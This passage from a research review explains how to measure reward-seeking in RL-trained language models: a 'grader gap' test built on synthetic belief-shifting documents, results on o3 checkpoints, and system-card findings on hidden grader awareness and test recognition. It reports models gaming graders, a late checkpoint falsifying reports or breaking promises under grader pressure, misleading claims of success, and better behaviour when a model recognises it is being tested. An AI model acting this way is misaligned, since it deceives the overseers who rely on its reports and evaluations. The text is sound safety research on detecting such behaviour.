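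A model's written reasoning about graders is a poor measure of reward-seeking, because the model can act on its beliefs about graders without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues therefore change those beliefs, using synthetic documents that present an invented fact as true, and measure whether the behaviour changes. Marks and colleagues also used such documents.

Teaching one belief is not enough. Suppose the documents say that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, and the model starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users like comprehensions, or simply have read a lot about them. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and another authority prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, the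 preferences are reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

The feature f is the use of comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader's preference, D is the other authority's, and rate_f is how often a copy uses f instead of ¬f. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the other authority's preference has a negative gap. The text given to both copies mentions comprehensions and loops, so a general increase in comprehensions cancels out.

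The other authority can be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When neither authority was the grader, the gap stayed small and changed less. This comparison controls for the possibility that later checkpoints might simply be better at learning from documents, which would have increased every gap.

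The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports. The beliefs barely affected the early checkpoint's honesty but strongly affected the late one's. An inspector who saw the late checkpoint behave honestly under a grader that rewards honesty would therefore have weak grounds for expecting honesty under a different grader.

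Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they had reason to know. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards. On comprehensions, its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had absorbed the hacking less deeply. Højmark and colleagues also finetuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had been trained to please.

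These checks support the method, although a tendency to please a named authority is probably easier to detect than one that arises by accident. The unmodified model also has a gap of 33 points, so a positive gap alone does not identify a reward hacker, and comparing checkpoints is more informative than looking at a single score. The trend during RL comes from one run, so it may not be typical.

Counting hacks in the rollouts cannot replace this measurement. A policy might always skip difficult tests as a learned behavior, with no representation of a grader, which is reward hacking without reward-seeking. A reward-seeking policy may never hack if its grader is sound, and its rollouts may look the same as those of a policy whose goal is to do the task well.

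### Grader awareness in Claude's training

Anthropic has looked for signs that its models think about graders during RL. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes computer-use tasks that mentioned neither training nor grading. When asked to write a post in a scheduling tool, an early checkpoint listed what "the grader probably checks". Another task asked the model to schedule something on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user, the model guessed that the grader's clock might show an earlier date.

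Anthropic did not see clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model. It then searched the model's activations for signs of it that never appeared in the text. It picked 50 random tokens from the model's turns in each of tens of thousands of RL episodes and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations in words. A Claude-based classifier judged whether each description was about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the pipeline found grader awareness that the prompt had not suggested and the model had not put into words. A second classifier judged grader awareness to be exploitative in 0.5% of all episodes, including those where the prompt mentioned grading.

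Anthropic does not trust the pipeline to give precise rates, and the error could be large in either direction. Suppose one flagged token is enough to flag an episode. If grader awareness shows up in 1% of an episode's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it 61% of the time, so the true rate could be much higher than the reported 5%. But if the pipeline wrongly flags just 0.1% of tokens, it will flag 4.9% of episodes that contain no grader awareness. Early experiments gave Anthropic some confidence that the tool's descriptions were not made up, but the 5% is best treated as a reason to look further.

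Grader awareness also doesn't necessarily cause bad behaviour. Opus 4.8 showed less concerning behaviour overall than earlier Claude models, including fewer misleading claims of success. Anthropic is concerned that, at the early stage, the model seemed to prioritise looking successful over succeeding.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports that grader awareness increased during training. This awareness varied between groups of coding environments and was lower in deployment settings. Suppressing it inside Mythos 5 changed how the model communicated in coding environments, which suggests that it affects behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card also found that the model increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward. A model could be aware of a grader without trying to please it,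 so the card's measurements of awareness are only indirect evidence of reward-seeking.

### What fixing the environment can settle

Inspection could have found the coding hacks, CoinRun's fixed coin and the growing use of code in Qwen2.5-Math's rollouts. Fixing a flaw also removes one cause of the problem, because the policy can no longer earn reward by exploiting it.

But a repair leaves the other causes in place. Creature words became more common even without the prompt whose reward favoured them, and the Diplomacy policy repeated diary entries that received no reward. A repair also does not undo what a policy has already learned.

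Inspection therefore supports some predictions well, while others need tests of the trained model:

| Prediction | Evidence from inspection | Test of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A hack will become more common on the training tasks | Good, if the grader accepts it and rollouts with it earn more than others on the same task | Count it at later checkpoints |
| A known hack will stop earning reward after a repair | Good, if someone runs it on the new grader | Look for new hacks that replace it |
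| A higher score means better skills | Weak, because even random rewards can raise scores | Use new problems and compare with better prompting |
| The habit will spread to other tasks | Weak, because those tasks have no rewards to read | Sample checkpoints on unrelated tasks |
| The model will behave as well under a different grader | Very weak, because reward-seeking can look like honest work | Change its beliefs about the grader |
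| Another model will learn the same thing from the same environment | Weak, because starting habits differ | Do a short training run on that model |

The first prediction can still fail because of shared weights or other rewards in the run. It is much safer than the later ones because it concerns tasks and prompts the inspector has read.

Tests of the trained model can also mislead, because the model may recognise them as tests. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's internal signs of recognising a test, misaligned behaviour increased moderately across 200 simulated scenarios. Suppressing unrelated directions in the activations also increased it, but usually by less. Both kinds of suppression made the model's output worse, so part of the increase may be damage from the method. The rest would mean that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat better behaved than it is.

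The timing of a test matters too. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training as well as after deployment. Testing only the final Opus 4.8 would probably have missed the open reasoning about graders seen in the early checkpoint, but that checkpoint alone would have made the reasoning look like a lasting habit.
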